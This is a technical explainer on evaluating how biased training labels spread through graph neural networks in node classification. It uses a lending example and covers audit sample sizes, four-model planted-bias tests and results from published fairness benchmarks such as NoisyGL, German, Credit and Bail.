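As the bias grew, the true gap tripled, but the gap measured on the biased labels fell slightly. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect".

A likely explanation is that when half of the labels were wrong, the models still drew the women's outlines fairly well and lost points wherever a test label was too small. Once most labels were too small, the models probably learned to draw small outlines, which matched most of the test labels. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 could behave similarly once more than half of the labels in a neighbourhood are wrong.

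### Where reference labels can come from

The lender's main options are to wait for later outcomes, ask people to re-examine files without knowing the client's group, audit a random sample, or simulate the bias so that the correct labels are known from the start.

**Later outcomes** work best when everyone has the chance to produce one. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, chose exam results because every pupil sat the exam. Job performance and loan repayment, by contrast, can't be observed for applicants who were rejected.

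**Blind re-annotation** can provide labels for people without a known outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts this way for patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of how doctors treated them. It scores predictions for patients with known outcomes as usual, and scores the rest separately against the experts' estimates of what would have happened. The separate scores show how much of a result depends on expert judgement.

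The lender's panel will make mistakes too. If it misjudged 10% of clients at random, equally often in each direction and in both groups, the copying model's equal opportunity gap would measure 0.36 instead of 0.40, because some of the people the panel calls creditworthy are not. Biased mistakes would be worse. The lender can check for them by copying Lenders and Calders' pilot study, which presented the same pupil to some participants as a boy and to others as a girl. Some pupils received lower grades when presented as boys.

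**An audited random sample** shows how a model performs on the whole population, as long as chance alone decides who is in it. The lender could have the panel examine a random sample of the 9,600 unlabelled clients, or approve a random sample of applications and see who repays. The second option is expensive because some of those clients will default.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had a sample of randomly approved loans. They also ran a simulation in which testing a model only on previously approved applicants underestimated the default rate among the loans it approved. The estimate was about 1.4%, compared with 21% on a representative sample.

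**Simulation** gives the evaluator correct labels for every node without extra work, but real prejudice may not follow the simulated rule. Lenders points out that many simulations flip the labels of people from one group regardless of their other characteristics, whereas the participants' guesses also depended on things like study time and alcohol consumption.

### When outcomes exist only for approved people

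Repayment is an appealing reference label because it does not depend on an officer's opinion, but the lender observes it only for clients who received a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that the new model is supposed to improve.

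Suppose all the approved clients in the first example repay their loans. The lender has outcomes for 50 men and 30 women, but none for the 20 women whom the officers wrongly refused. The copying model approves all 80 people with an outcome, so its equal opportunity gap is again zero, even though every label in the test set is now correct.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a lender will always find an equal opportunity gap of zero if it evaluates its past decisions using only the people it approved. The gap is the difference between groups in the share of creditworthy people approved, and among approved people that share is 100% by definition.

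One response is to predict the missing outcomes. The share of creditworthy women approved then becomes

approved women who repaid ÷ (approved women who repaid + refused women predicted to repay)

The correct value is 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 0.6. If the predictor identifies only 10 of the 20 wrongly refused women, and never wrongly predicts repayment, the result is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If it identifies none of them, the result is 1 and the gap disappears. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the general form of this error, which grows with the group's refusal rate and with the predictor's average error on refused people. A predictor trained on the officers' decisions would make this error largest for the women they treated unfairly.

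Another response is to give more weight to approved clients who resemble refused ones. This requires some approved clients of every kind. If the unfair office approved no women with irregular incomes, no weighting can show whether such women would have repaid. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail in this situation, even if the data include everything that influenced the decisions. More generally, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the data alone cannot determine a gap that depends on the outcome without further assumptions.

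Kozodoi and colleagues make their assumption explicit by assigning each refused applicant a probability of default. Their method draws random outcomes from those probabilities many times and averages the resulting scores. On the real loans, they compared its estimates with performance on the randomly approved sample. The typical error in the estimated AUC was 0.01, compared with 0.12 when they ignored refused applicants. They measured only overall performance, without comparing groups. If the assumed probabilities of default were too high for women, the method could still hide a gap between groups.

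### When a missing test counts as a negative

Some records turn a missing outcome into a wrong label. In hospital data, a patient who never had a test often counts as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study this problem under the name disparate censorship. In their model,

recorded label = true label × test

where the test variable is 1 for a tested patient and 0 for an untested one. If doctors test women less often than equally ill men, more ill women end up with the label "healthy". A lender would create the same kind of label bias by recording everyone it refused as a bad risk.

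Chang and Wiens first simulated patients, so that they knew who was ill. In one setting, 17% of the first group and 33% of the second had the disease, but the first group was twice as likely to get a test. They scored models against the true labels. The median AUC was 0.66 for models trained on the recorded labels, 0.82 for models trained only on tested patients, and 0.79 for their own method, which estimates the labels of untested patients and takes account of how likely each patient was to get a test. The largest gap between the groups, measured as the area between their ROC curves, was smaller with their method (0.060) than with training on tested patients only (0.083).

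Chang and Wiens then used records of 5,301 hospital patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. About 90% of these patients had a blood test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true. They simulated biased testing policies and gave a negative label to every patient who would have gone untested. Other evaluators can use the same design in a population where nearly everyone has a recorded outcome.

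The sepsis results also show that a method can have a small gap between groups and still predict poorly. Several methods had a smaller gap than a model trained on the true labels, but one of them ranked patients worse than chance, with a median AUC of 0.34. An evaluator should therefore report both the gap and the accuracy against the reference labels, and compare them with the results of a model trained on reference labels.

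### What an evaluator can learn without reference labels

An estimate of how many labels are wrong can narrow the possible range of the gap, even without reference labels for individual people. Suppose a model approves 28 of the 30 women with a recorded approval and 12 of the 70 with a recorded refusal. It also approves 93% of creditworthy men, so the recorded equal opportunity gap is zero. The lender believes 20 of the women's recorded refusals are wrong but doesn't know which ones.

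At best, if all 12 of the extra women the model approves are among those 20, it approves 40 of the 50 creditworthy women. At worst, if none of them are, it approves 28. The true gap is therefore between 13 and 37 points, which is a wide range but excludes zero.

Fogliato and colleagues derived limits of this kind and applied them to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Its developers and critics judged it by rearrests, which miss people who reoffend without getting caught. Fogliato and colleagues considered the case where white and Black defendants reoffended equally often, which would mean that an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended undetected. For most ways of dividing those people between high and low risk scores, the two groups' error rates differed more than they did when measured by rearrests.

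Parikh and colleagues instead look for suspicious labels. They train models on part of the data, predict the rest, and count confident disagreements between predictions and labels in each group. When they shrank half of the women's labels in the face images, the suspected error rate was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men. But when they shrank all of them, the signal weakened because the models had learned the bias. On images of skin lesions, the rate was already twice as high for darker skin before they added any bias, and the method could not distinguish problems with the labels from problems with the images. The method can help a lender decide which files to re-examine first, but those files could not replace a random sample.

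### How many nodes to audit

Suppose the lender wants to detect an equal opportunity gap of 0.1 among its unlabelled clients. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding a gap of that size. If the model approves a share p of creditworthy men and a share q of creditworthy women, the standard formula is

creditworthy clients needed per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

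With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, this gives 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290. The lender doesn't know in advance who is creditworthy, so it has to audit more people than that. If half of each group is creditworthy, it needs twice as many:

| Approval rates of creditworthy men and women | Creditworthy clients needed per group | Clients to audit per group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 140 | 280 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 580 |
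| 55% and 45% | 390 | 780 |

An audit of 200 men and 200 women would include only about 100 creditworthy people from each group. With approval rates near those in the middle row, it could reliably detect a gap of about 17 points but not one of 10.

Detecting a transferred gap can take fewer audits, because both models make predictions for the same people. Suppose training on the recorded labels makes a model refuse 10% of the creditworthy women it would otherwise approve, and changes nothing else. By the same approximation, about 70 creditworthy women would be enough to detect the difference. The number would rise if the two models also disagreed about many other people. The lender would still need reference labels for its 400 training clients to train the second model.

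These figures assume that each audited client provides independent information. Linked clients often don't, because their predictions depend on many of the same labels. If one wrong label causes the model to refuse ten neighbouring women, auditing all ten gives little more evidence than auditing one. A common approximation is

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of clients audited, m is the number from each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With 290 creditworthy women in clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is about 150. The lender would need about 550 women to make up for the loss.

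If the lender only wants to know the gap for one trained model on its own graph, it can avoid this loss by choosing clients at random instead of auditing whole neighbourhoods. Random selection helps less if the lender wants to know whether the same training method would produce a similar gap with other biased labels. In a graph with 20 equally sized clusters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample for that question cannot exceed 200, however many clients the panel examines. Near that limit, retraining the model with different labelled nodes is more informative than auditing more clients.

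## Measuring the spread by planting a known bias

An evaluator can start with a graph whose labels are good enough to serve as the reference, such as a graph of past borrowers whose repayment records are all known. The evaluator alters some of those labels to imitate the officers' bias and measures how much the model's predictions for the other borrowers change. Because the evaluator planted the errors, they know exactly which labels are wrong and what the model would have predicted without them.

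### The four models

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the nodes into training, validation and test nodes. The test nodes serve as the unlabelled nodes.
2. Pick a share of one group's positive labels among the training nodes and change them to negative. For example, change 40% of creditworthy women from "approve" to "refuse". Leave every other label alone.
3. Train a graph model twice, once on the original labels and once on the altered ones.
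4. Do the same with a features-only model.
5. Score all four models on the unlabelled nodes, using their original labels.

All four models need the same training nodes and tuning procedure. The features-only model should also resemble the graph model as closely as possible, because otherwise a difference between them could come from their size or training rather than from the edges. This is easy with a GCN, which becomes an MLP if the evaluator deletes every edge, because each node then averages over itself alone.

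Suppose the four models have these statistical parity gaps:

| Model | Gap, original labels | Gap, altered labels | Transferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Features-only model | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The part due to the graph is

graph's part = graph model's transferred gap − features-only model's transferred gap = 0.11 − 0.06 = 0.05

So 6 points of the bias would have reached unlabelled women through the features alone, and using the edges added 5. If half of the women are creditworthy, changing 40% of their positive labels adds 20 points to the gap in the training labels. The graph model passed on only 11 of those points, so it didn't amplify the bias.

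Each of the four models is necessary. If the graph model had started with a gap of 0.09 instead of 0.04, its transferred gap would be 0.06 and the graph's part would be zero, even though the two gaps after training on altered labels would still be 0.15 and 0.10. Leaving out the features-only model is a common mistake. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024) points out that graph fairness studies do not always include an MLP. Label propagation does not need a features-only model for comparison, because it cannot predict anything without edges and its whole transferred gap is therefore due to the graph.

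The graph's part can also be negative if nearby correct labels outweigh the altered ones, so evaluators should keep the signs of all four gaps.

The closest published template is the experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which follows similar steps on tabular data. They planted bias in two forms. The first gave members of one group the positive label with a chosen probability. The second also gave everyone else the negative label with the same probability. If half of each group starts out positive and the probability is 40%, the gap between the groups' positive-label rates is 20 percentage points in the first form and 40 in the second. An evaluator should therefore report the gap in the altered labels as well as the flip rate.

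### Controls

Label errors can create a gap between groups even when they affect both groups equally. Suppose a model trained on the original labels gives every creditworthy woman a score of 0.55 and every creditworthy man 0.65. If the evaluator flips 20% of the positive labels in both groups, the scores fall to about 0.44 and 0.52. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model refuses all of these women and approves all of the men. To measure this effect, the evaluator should repeat the test with the same total number of flips, in the same direction, but at an equal rate in both groups. If the transferred gap is 0.04 in this test and 0.11 with the planted bias, only about 0.07 is due to targeting women.

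Another control tests whether it matters who is linked to whom. The evaluator picks two random edges, a–b and c–d, replaces them with a–d and c–b, and repeats this many times, skipping any swap that would duplicate an edge or join a node to itself. Every node keeps the same number of neighbours, but the neighbours are now close to random. If the graph's part is still 0.05 after retraining on the rewired graph, homophily is not the cause, and the evaluator should look for some other difference between the two models. In a variant, the evaluator swaps only when b and d are of the same sex. This preserves sensitive homophily exactly but breaks up the rest of the pattern, so it shows how much of the effect sensitive homophily can produce by itself.

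The rewired graph needs its own model trained on the original labels, because changing edges can change a gap without any label errors. In *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022) added a small number of edges between nodes with opposite groups and opposite labels. This made the GNNs' predictions significantly less fair without a significant drop in accuracy.

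The position of the flips matters as much as their number. Flips scattered at random are the easiest for neighbouring labels to outweigh, so a model could pass a test that uses only those and still fail with the unfair office. To cluster the flips, the evaluator can start from one creditworthy woman in the training set and flip the labels of those closest to her in the graph until the total is the same. If the features also reveal the cluster, as an address would reveal the office, the features-only model can learn the bias too, and the transferred gap may be large even though the graph contributes little to it.

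A single flip rate can also mislead, because a cut-off makes the response uneven. Suppose a model knows each client's sex and creditworthiness, and flipping a share e of creditworthy women's labels lowers their average score to 1 − e. If scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.15, a normal approximation gives these equal opportunity gaps, in percentage points:

| Labels flipped | Gap in the training labels | Transferred gap |
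|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 20 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 |
| 40% | 40 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 60 | 75 |

An evaluator who tested only a 20% rate would conclude that almost nothing spreads, and one who tested only 60% would report amplification. Testing a rate of zero is also useful. The "altered" models then use the original labels with a different random start, so any transferred gap is training noise.

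That noise can be large, so the whole test needs repeating with different training nodes and different flips. The graph's part combines four gaps, so if the gaps vary independently, its standard deviation is twice that of a single gap. Jiang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points for a GCN's parity gap on Pokec-z. If all four models varied that much, the graph's part would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Detecting a true effect of 5 points with 80% probability would then require about eight splits, and detecting an effect of 2 points would require about 45. Using the same training nodes for all four models within each split usually reduces the number of splits needed, because an unusual split tends to move all four gaps in the same direction.

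### Where the damage falls

An average over all unlabelled nodes does not show whether the bias stays near the altered labels. The evaluator knows where those labels are, so she can group the unlabelled women by the number of edges to the nearest one. In this invented example, men's approval rates do not change, and the table gives the fall in women's approval rate when the altered labels replace the originals:

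| Edges to nearest altered label | Share of women | Graph model | Features-only model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24 points | 8 points | 16 points |
| 2 | 50% | 8 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| 3 or more | 25% | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| All | 100% | 11 points | 6 points | 5 points |

The last row contains the transferred gaps from the four-model example. Almost all of the graph's contribution comes from women directly linked to an altered label. Women three or more edges away also lose approvals, but they lose as many under the features-only model, which suggests that the bias reaches them through the learned weights. Under the features-only model, women close to the altered labels still lose more approvals than women farther away, because linked people tend to have similar features. Without the features-only column, an evaluator would attribute the whole pattern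 to message passing.

The table compares the same women under two sets of labels, which is more reliable than comparing one model's accuracy at different distances. Han and colleagues found that predictions are usually better close to labelled nodes, so the benefit of being near a labelled node may partly offset the harm from an altered label. If the flips are scattered, the evaluator can also repeat the table around the creditworthy women in the training set whose labels she could have flipped but didn't. She chose which labels to flip at random, so a larger loss around the altered ones is good evidence that they caused it.

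In a dense graph, where distance hardly distinguishes between people, the share of altered neighbours works better:

share of altered neighbours = neighbours with an altered label ÷ neighbours with any label

A woman has a share of 50% if one of her two labelled neighbours has an altered label, and 5% if one of 20 does, although she is one edge from an altered label in both cases. People with no labelled neighbours need a separate row. The evaluator should produce the same tables for men, who may lose approvals too.

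### Biased validation labels

Most training procedures use validation labels to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. If those labels contain the same bias, they favour a model that has learned it. Suppose the validation set has 400 people, including 40 creditworthy women whose labels say "refuse". The evaluator must choose between two versions of a model:

| Version | Other mistakes | Treatment of the 40 women | Accuracy, biased validation labels | Accuracy, original labels |
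|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | refuses all | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| B | 40 | approves all | 80% | 90% |

Validating on the biased labels leads to choosing A, while validating on the original labels leads to choosing B. Choosing the version with the smallest group gap on the biased labels would also be unsafe. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong. Measured against the labels with errors, their classifier finds half of the positives in each group. Measured against the correct labels, it finds two thirds of the positives in the group that had errors and half in the other.

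Flipping only training labels therefore measures only how much bias spreads when the evaluator can still choose models with correct labels. The lender has no such labels, since the same officers decided on every file. A second set of runs should also apply the flip rule to the validation nodes. If the graph model's transferred gap is 0.11 with correct validation labels and 0.16 with biased ones, biased selection accounts for the additional 0.05. The test labels stay unchanged in both sets of runs.

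### What NoisyGL measured

*NoisyGL*, a benchmark published in 2024, provides the largest body of evidence on how planted errors spread through GNNs. It compares a plain GCN with 17 methods designed to withstand wrong labels, ten made for graphs and seven from research on other kinds of data. It covers eight graphs: three citation networks, a co-author network, two graphs of products bought together on Amazon, and two social networks. *NoisyGL* plants errors in both the training and validation labels, keeps the test labels clean, and runs each experiment ten times.

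They mainly used two types of error. With uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With pair noise, each class has one fixed partner, and wrong labels always name that partner. The benchmark also includes results for a third type, which it calls asymmetric noise. These are the GCN's accuracies on the Cora citation network, where it reached 80.7% with clean labels:

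| Wrong labels | Uniform | Asymmetric | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| 20% | 75.9% | 74.3% | 73.1% |
| 30% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| 40% | 67.9% | 62.6% | 54.0% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 55.6% | 44.2% |

Pair noise does the most damage because it gives all of a class's mislabelled nodes the same wrong label. Cora has seven classes, so if 40% of a class's labels are wrong under uniform noise, 60% are still correct and each of the six wrong classes gets about 7%. Under pair noise, one wrong class gets the full 40%. The researchers tested this explanation by checking how often the GCN predicted the wrong labels that mislabelled training nodes had been given. With half of the labels wrong, it did this for 70% of the mislabelled nodes under pair noise on the Amazon computer graph, compared with 22% under uniform noise. On Cora the figures were 93% and 76%, and on the PubMed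 citation network they were almost equal. The researchers add that message passing can increase the damage by giving neighbours similar representations, which shifts whole neighbourhoods towards the wrong class.

The lender's problem has only two classes, so a wrong label is always the other class. Flipping 40% of creditworthy women's labels leaves a 60–40 split among them, as pair noise would. Results for uniform noise on graphs with many classes will therefore tend to understate the harm of the planted bias.

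To measure spread, the researchers sorted unlabelled nodes by whether they had a correctly labelled training node as a neighbour, a wrongly labelled one, or no labelled neighbour at all. This table gives the plain GCN's accuracy in each case, with 30% uniform noise:

| Graph | Average neighbours | Correctly labelled neighbour | No labelled neighbour | Wrongly labelled neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
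| Citeseer | 2.7 | 74.7% | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Cora | 3.9 | 80.8% | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 69.5% | 59.5% | 27.1% |
| Amazon photo | 31.1 | 92.2% | 89.7% | 87.0% |
| Amazon computers | 35.8 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 77.3% |
| BlogCatalog | 66.1 | 71.4% | 70.6% | 72.3% |

On the sparse graphs, a wrongly labelled neighbour was much worse than no labelled neighbour. On the dense ones it made little difference, and on BlogCatalog none that stands out from the variation between runs. The researchers' explanation is that a node in a sparse graph has few labelled neighbours, so one wrong label can dominate, whereas a node in a dense graph has many others to draw on. The PubMed figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 21 points, but the co-author network shows a similar drop, from 83% to 56%. (The benchmark describes the difference on Cora as a decrease of 36%. This is relative to the starting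 accuracy, and the drop is 29 percentage points.)

Three of the graph methods reduced this spread by changing the edges the model uses. One of them, NRGNN, scored 79% on Cora nodes with a wrongly labelled neighbour, compared with 52% for the GCN, but it was less accurate than the GCN in all three columns on the Amazon photo graph. No method beat the GCN on every graph, and none of the graph methods beat it on Flickr, the other social network. Most of the seven general methods did not make the GCN substantially more robust, and some did much worse than the plain GCN on particular graphs. On the Amazon computer graph, two of them scored 47% and 34% on nodes with a correctly labelled neighbour, compared with 83% for the GCN.

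Some methods are also too slow for a test with many repetitions. Testing five flip rates, each in scattered and clustered versions, with ten splits requires training the graph model 110 times. At the speeds recorded on the co-author network, this would take about 14 seconds for a GCN and about 12 hours for RNCGLN, the slowest method in the benchmark.

Because the wrong labels are chosen at random, the large drops on the sparse graphs are strong evidence that errors affect nearby nodes. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of edges from the effect of similar features, because all 18 models use the graph. It also doesn't test label bias directly. The chance that a label is wrong depends only on the node's class, so two groups with the same mix of classes would have the same error rate on average, and the benchmark does not measure gaps between groups.

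### Studies with errors that depend on the group

No published graph study appears to carry out the whole four-model design. The nearest ones each have some of its parts:

| Study | Errors depend on group | Graph model | Features-only model | Group gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NoisyGL* | no | yes | no | no |
| Kim and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
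| Sulaiman and Roy | yes | no | yes | yes |

Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, used a dataset of a million bank account applications labeled as fraudulent or not. They flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels of applicants aged 50 and over, left younger applicants' labels unchanged, and scored the resulting models on clean data. Their method links each applicant to the ten most similar ones, but it uses this graph only to find and correct suspicious labels. The final classifier, LightGBM, uses decision trees and ignores edges. The study compares two ways of correcting labels, so it does not provide a transferred gap.

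In Sulaiman and Roy's set-up, only about 1.15% of applications are fraudulent, so flipping 20% of both kinds of label raises the recorded fraud rate among older applicants to about 21%. Nearly all of the planted errors are legitimate applications labelled as fraud. Sulaiman and Roy note that *Fair-OBNC* (2024), whose protocol they follow, found little effect from flipping only positive (fraud) labels, probably because the data contain so few. An evaluator who flips labels in only one direction should check that there are enough of them to flip.

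They also shuffled applicants' age groups before planting the errors, so that age had no relation to the labels or features. In a table, this removes any existing gap between the groups. On a graph, it would also reduce sensitive homophily to the level expected by chance. Neither features nor edges would then reveal an applicant's group, and a model that did not receive age as an input would spread the damage evenly over young and old. A graph test should therefore leave the groups unshuffled and use the model trained on the original labels to account for the existing gap.

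Some studies instead generate graphs with an adjustable amount of bias. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026), a single setting controls how often edges cross between groups, how closely group membership follows the graph's communities, and how strongly features, group and label are correlated, so when the gap grows, you can't tell which change caused it. *Grad2Fair* (2026) uses separate synthetic graphs for attribute bias and structural bias. This is more informative, but it still doesn't include label bias as a separate cause.

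### Is planted bias too simple?

Real prejudice rarely works like flipping the labels of a random 40% of creditworthy women. A loan officer may doubt only women with irregular incomes, or only those with ambiguous files. Prejudice can also affect more than the labels. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* describes errors in node features that carry over into both the edges and the labels. If an officer understates women's incomes and the lender links clients with similar incomes, the same error will affect the features, edges and decisions. A test that changes only labels would miss the effects of the incorrect features and edges.

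Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) made it clearer how much this matters in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, which compared six types of label error on ten graphs. Two were uniform and pair noise. Three others made errors more likely for nodes that differ from their neighbours, have features unusual for their class, or were hard for a trained GNN to classify. For the last type, they had a language model label each node from its text and kept its mistakes. For example, the model labelled the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* "Middle East" instead of "World", an error a person might make. On each graph, they gave the other five types the same error rate as the language model.

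These are the accuracies of GraphSAGE, a GNN that uses separate weights for a node and its neighbours, on three of the graphs:

| Graph | Wrong labels | Clean | Uniform | Pair | Differs from neighbours | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (papers) | 31% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 80.2% | 70.3% |
| History (books) | 32% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 81.7% | 66.5% |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 28% | 81.9% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 64.2% | 57.7% |

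On History, random errors reduced performance by less than one point, while the same number of errors from the language model reduced it by nearly 17. Across the ten graphs, the language model's errors did more damage than uniform noise on nine and more than pair noise on seven. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the errors being concentrated on particular nodes and on a few plausible wrong classes. But on Cora-ML, errors that followed the graph's structure did less damage than uniform noise. A simple planted bias could therefore understate or overstate the effect of a real one with the same error rate.

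This is a good reason not to use the size of a planted effect to estimate what happened to the lender's clients, but it is a weaker objection to the test itself. The evaluator chose the flips and kept everything else the same, so the flips caused the transferred gap, apart from training noise. Comparing real records can't establish the cause with that certainty. A clear transferred gap shows that a model can spread bias to people whom no officer judged, and it refutes any assurance that the graph will average the errors away. The test also lets the evaluator compare models under identical conditions. A result near zero is less informative because it applies only to the pattern of errors tested, so an evaluator should try clustered flips before relying on it.

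An evaluator can also make the planted rule more realistic without losing these advantages. Kim and colleagues give every node its own probability of an error and draw a fixed number of nodes in proportion to those probabilities. An evaluator could limit the draw to creditworthy women and give a higher probability to those with irregular incomes or near one office. Every rule would alter the same number of labels, so any change in the transferred gap beyond the variation between runs would come from which women the rule selected.

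## Choosing test graphs and baselines

Most published results on fairness in node classification come from six graphs. German, Credit and Bail began as ordinary tables, and researchers turned them into graphs by adding edges between similar rows. Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA come from social networks. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024) give their sizes in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*:

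| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Label | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 bank clients | 21,742 | good or bad credit risk | men and women |
| Credit | 30,000 card holders | 1,421,858 | default or no default | two age groups |
| Bail | 18,876 defendants | 311,870 | "bail" or "no bail" | Black and white |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | 617,958 | field of work | two regions |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | 517,047 | field of work | two regions |
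| NBA | 403 players | 10,621 | salary above or below the median | US and other nationalities |

### What the labels record

A graph can show existing label bias only if its labels could be biased and there is a better standard to compare them with. So it matters whether a label records a decision, an outcome or how people describe themselves.

Credit's labels record whether clients defaulted on a card payment, so they don't depend on an officer's opinion. That leaves little label bias to find, but it makes the labels a good reference for a test that adds bias deliberately. They cover only people who already had a card, so they can't show whether rejected applicants would have defaulted.

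The Bail graph is also called Recidivism, which suggests that its label records reoffending. If so, the label depends partly on policing, like the rearrests used to judge COMPAS. Papers usually describe the task as deciding who deserves bail, but *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the graph contains only defendants whom US state courts had released on bail, so the label can hardly record a judge's decision to grant it.

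The labels in the German graph are usually described as "credit risk", which could mean a banker's rating or a record of repayment. A rating could be biased, but the graph contains no data to check it against. A repayment record would exist only for people who got a loan.

Pokec's labels come from users' own profiles. Users may describe their work inaccurately, but no decision-maker judged them. The NBA labels are based on salaries, which clubs set. If clubs underpaid foreign players, the labels would be accurate records of pay but a biased measure of ability.

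None of the six graphs has a second, less biased set of labels like the one in *ABCFair*'s school data, so they are suitable only for tests with planted bias. Credit is the closest match to the lender's problem, while Pokec has the advantage that people made its edges themselves.

### Whether the edges help

Qian and colleagues tuned an MLP and a GCN on all six graphs and averaged five runs. The second column below is the accuracy of giving every node the more common label, calculated from the label counts. Gaps are in percentage points.

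| Graph | Same answer for everyone | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | Parity gap, MLP | Parity gap, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Credit | 78% | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Bail | 62% | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Pokec-z | 54% | 65.2% | 69.4% | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Pokec-n | 51% | 67.4% | 70.2% | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| NBA | about 50% | 67.3% | 72.0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

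On the three graphs made from tables, the GCN was not meaningfully more accurate than the MLP, and its parity gap was much larger. This is probably because researchers drew the edges from the features, so the edges mostly repeat information the MLP already gets. On Credit, both models were less accurate than a rule that predicts "no default" for everyone.

Qian and colleagues conclude that uninformative edges are the main problem with all six graphs. Their results don't support this for Pokec and NBA, where the GCN was three to five points more accurate than the MLP.

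They also count the edges of each type, which makes it possible to compare homophily with the level that random edges would produce:

| Graph | Label homophily | By chance | Sensitive homophily | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Credit | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Bail | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

German's edges carry almost no information about credit risk but a good deal about gender. This is consistent with the GCN having the same accuracy as the MLP on German but a gap five times as large. German is a reasonable stress test, but a lender who checked this would have no reason to use a graph model on it.

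In Bail, by contrast, edges are informative about the label but barely about race, so averaging over neighbours should make race harder to infer. Bail is therefore a useful control for testing whether sensitive homophily spreads bias.

The GCN's larger gap on Bail, 7.4 points, nearly matches the 7.5-point gap between the two racial groups in the recorded labels, so it may not come from the graph. German's labels also differ by 7.5 points between men and women, but the GCN's gap there is nearly five times as large. Evaluators should always compare the gap in the predictions with the gap in the labels.

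The NBA graph is too small for these tests. The single-run accuracies that Qian and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of 71 players. Even if half of those players were American, chance alone would give the parity gap a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The reported standard deviation of about one point comes from repeating the training with different random starts, so it leaves out most of this uncertainty.

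### How researchers built the graph

Someone who turns a table into a graph has to decide how similar two rows must be to share an edge. *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (Merchant and Castillo, 2023) uses a similarity threshold of 0.8 for German and 0.7 for Credit, but other choices would have been equally defensible.

Graphs with the same name can therefore differ. Dong and colleagues list 200,526 edges for Credit, about a seventh of the number in Qian and colleagues' version, which has the same number of clients. Some differences come only from how edges are counted. Ye and colleagues list 2,873,716 edges for Credit, which is exactly the total for Qian and colleagues' version if each edge is counted in both directions and each client also has an edge to itself.

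The threshold can change how much bias spreads. In the two-group model of label propagation with 20% of neighbours labelled, raising the own-group share of neighbours from 60% to 80% more than quadruples the score gap. A loose threshold that adds edges between men and women would therefore make the method look safer. If the threshold is strict, unusual clients can end up with no edges, and label propagation then has nothing to base their scores on.

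Qian and colleagues' replacement datasets show how large the effect of edges can be. For "New German", they kept the clients, features and labels but removed 4,000 edges between people of the same gender with different labels, and added 2,500 between people who shared both. They edited Bail and Credit in similar ways. (For Credit, they report removing 30,000 edges, but their totals differ by 300,000.) These are the GCN's results before and after:

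| Graph | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.5% → 82.1% | 36.7 → 24.5 | 28.8 → 6.2 |
| Bail | 84.5% → 92.2% | 7.4 → 10.0 | 4.3 → 4.5 |
| Credit | 73.6% → 82.6% | 11.5 → 16.9 | 9.6 → 24.3 |

The edits cut German's equal opportunity gap by more than three quarters and more than doubled Credit's, although no label had changed.

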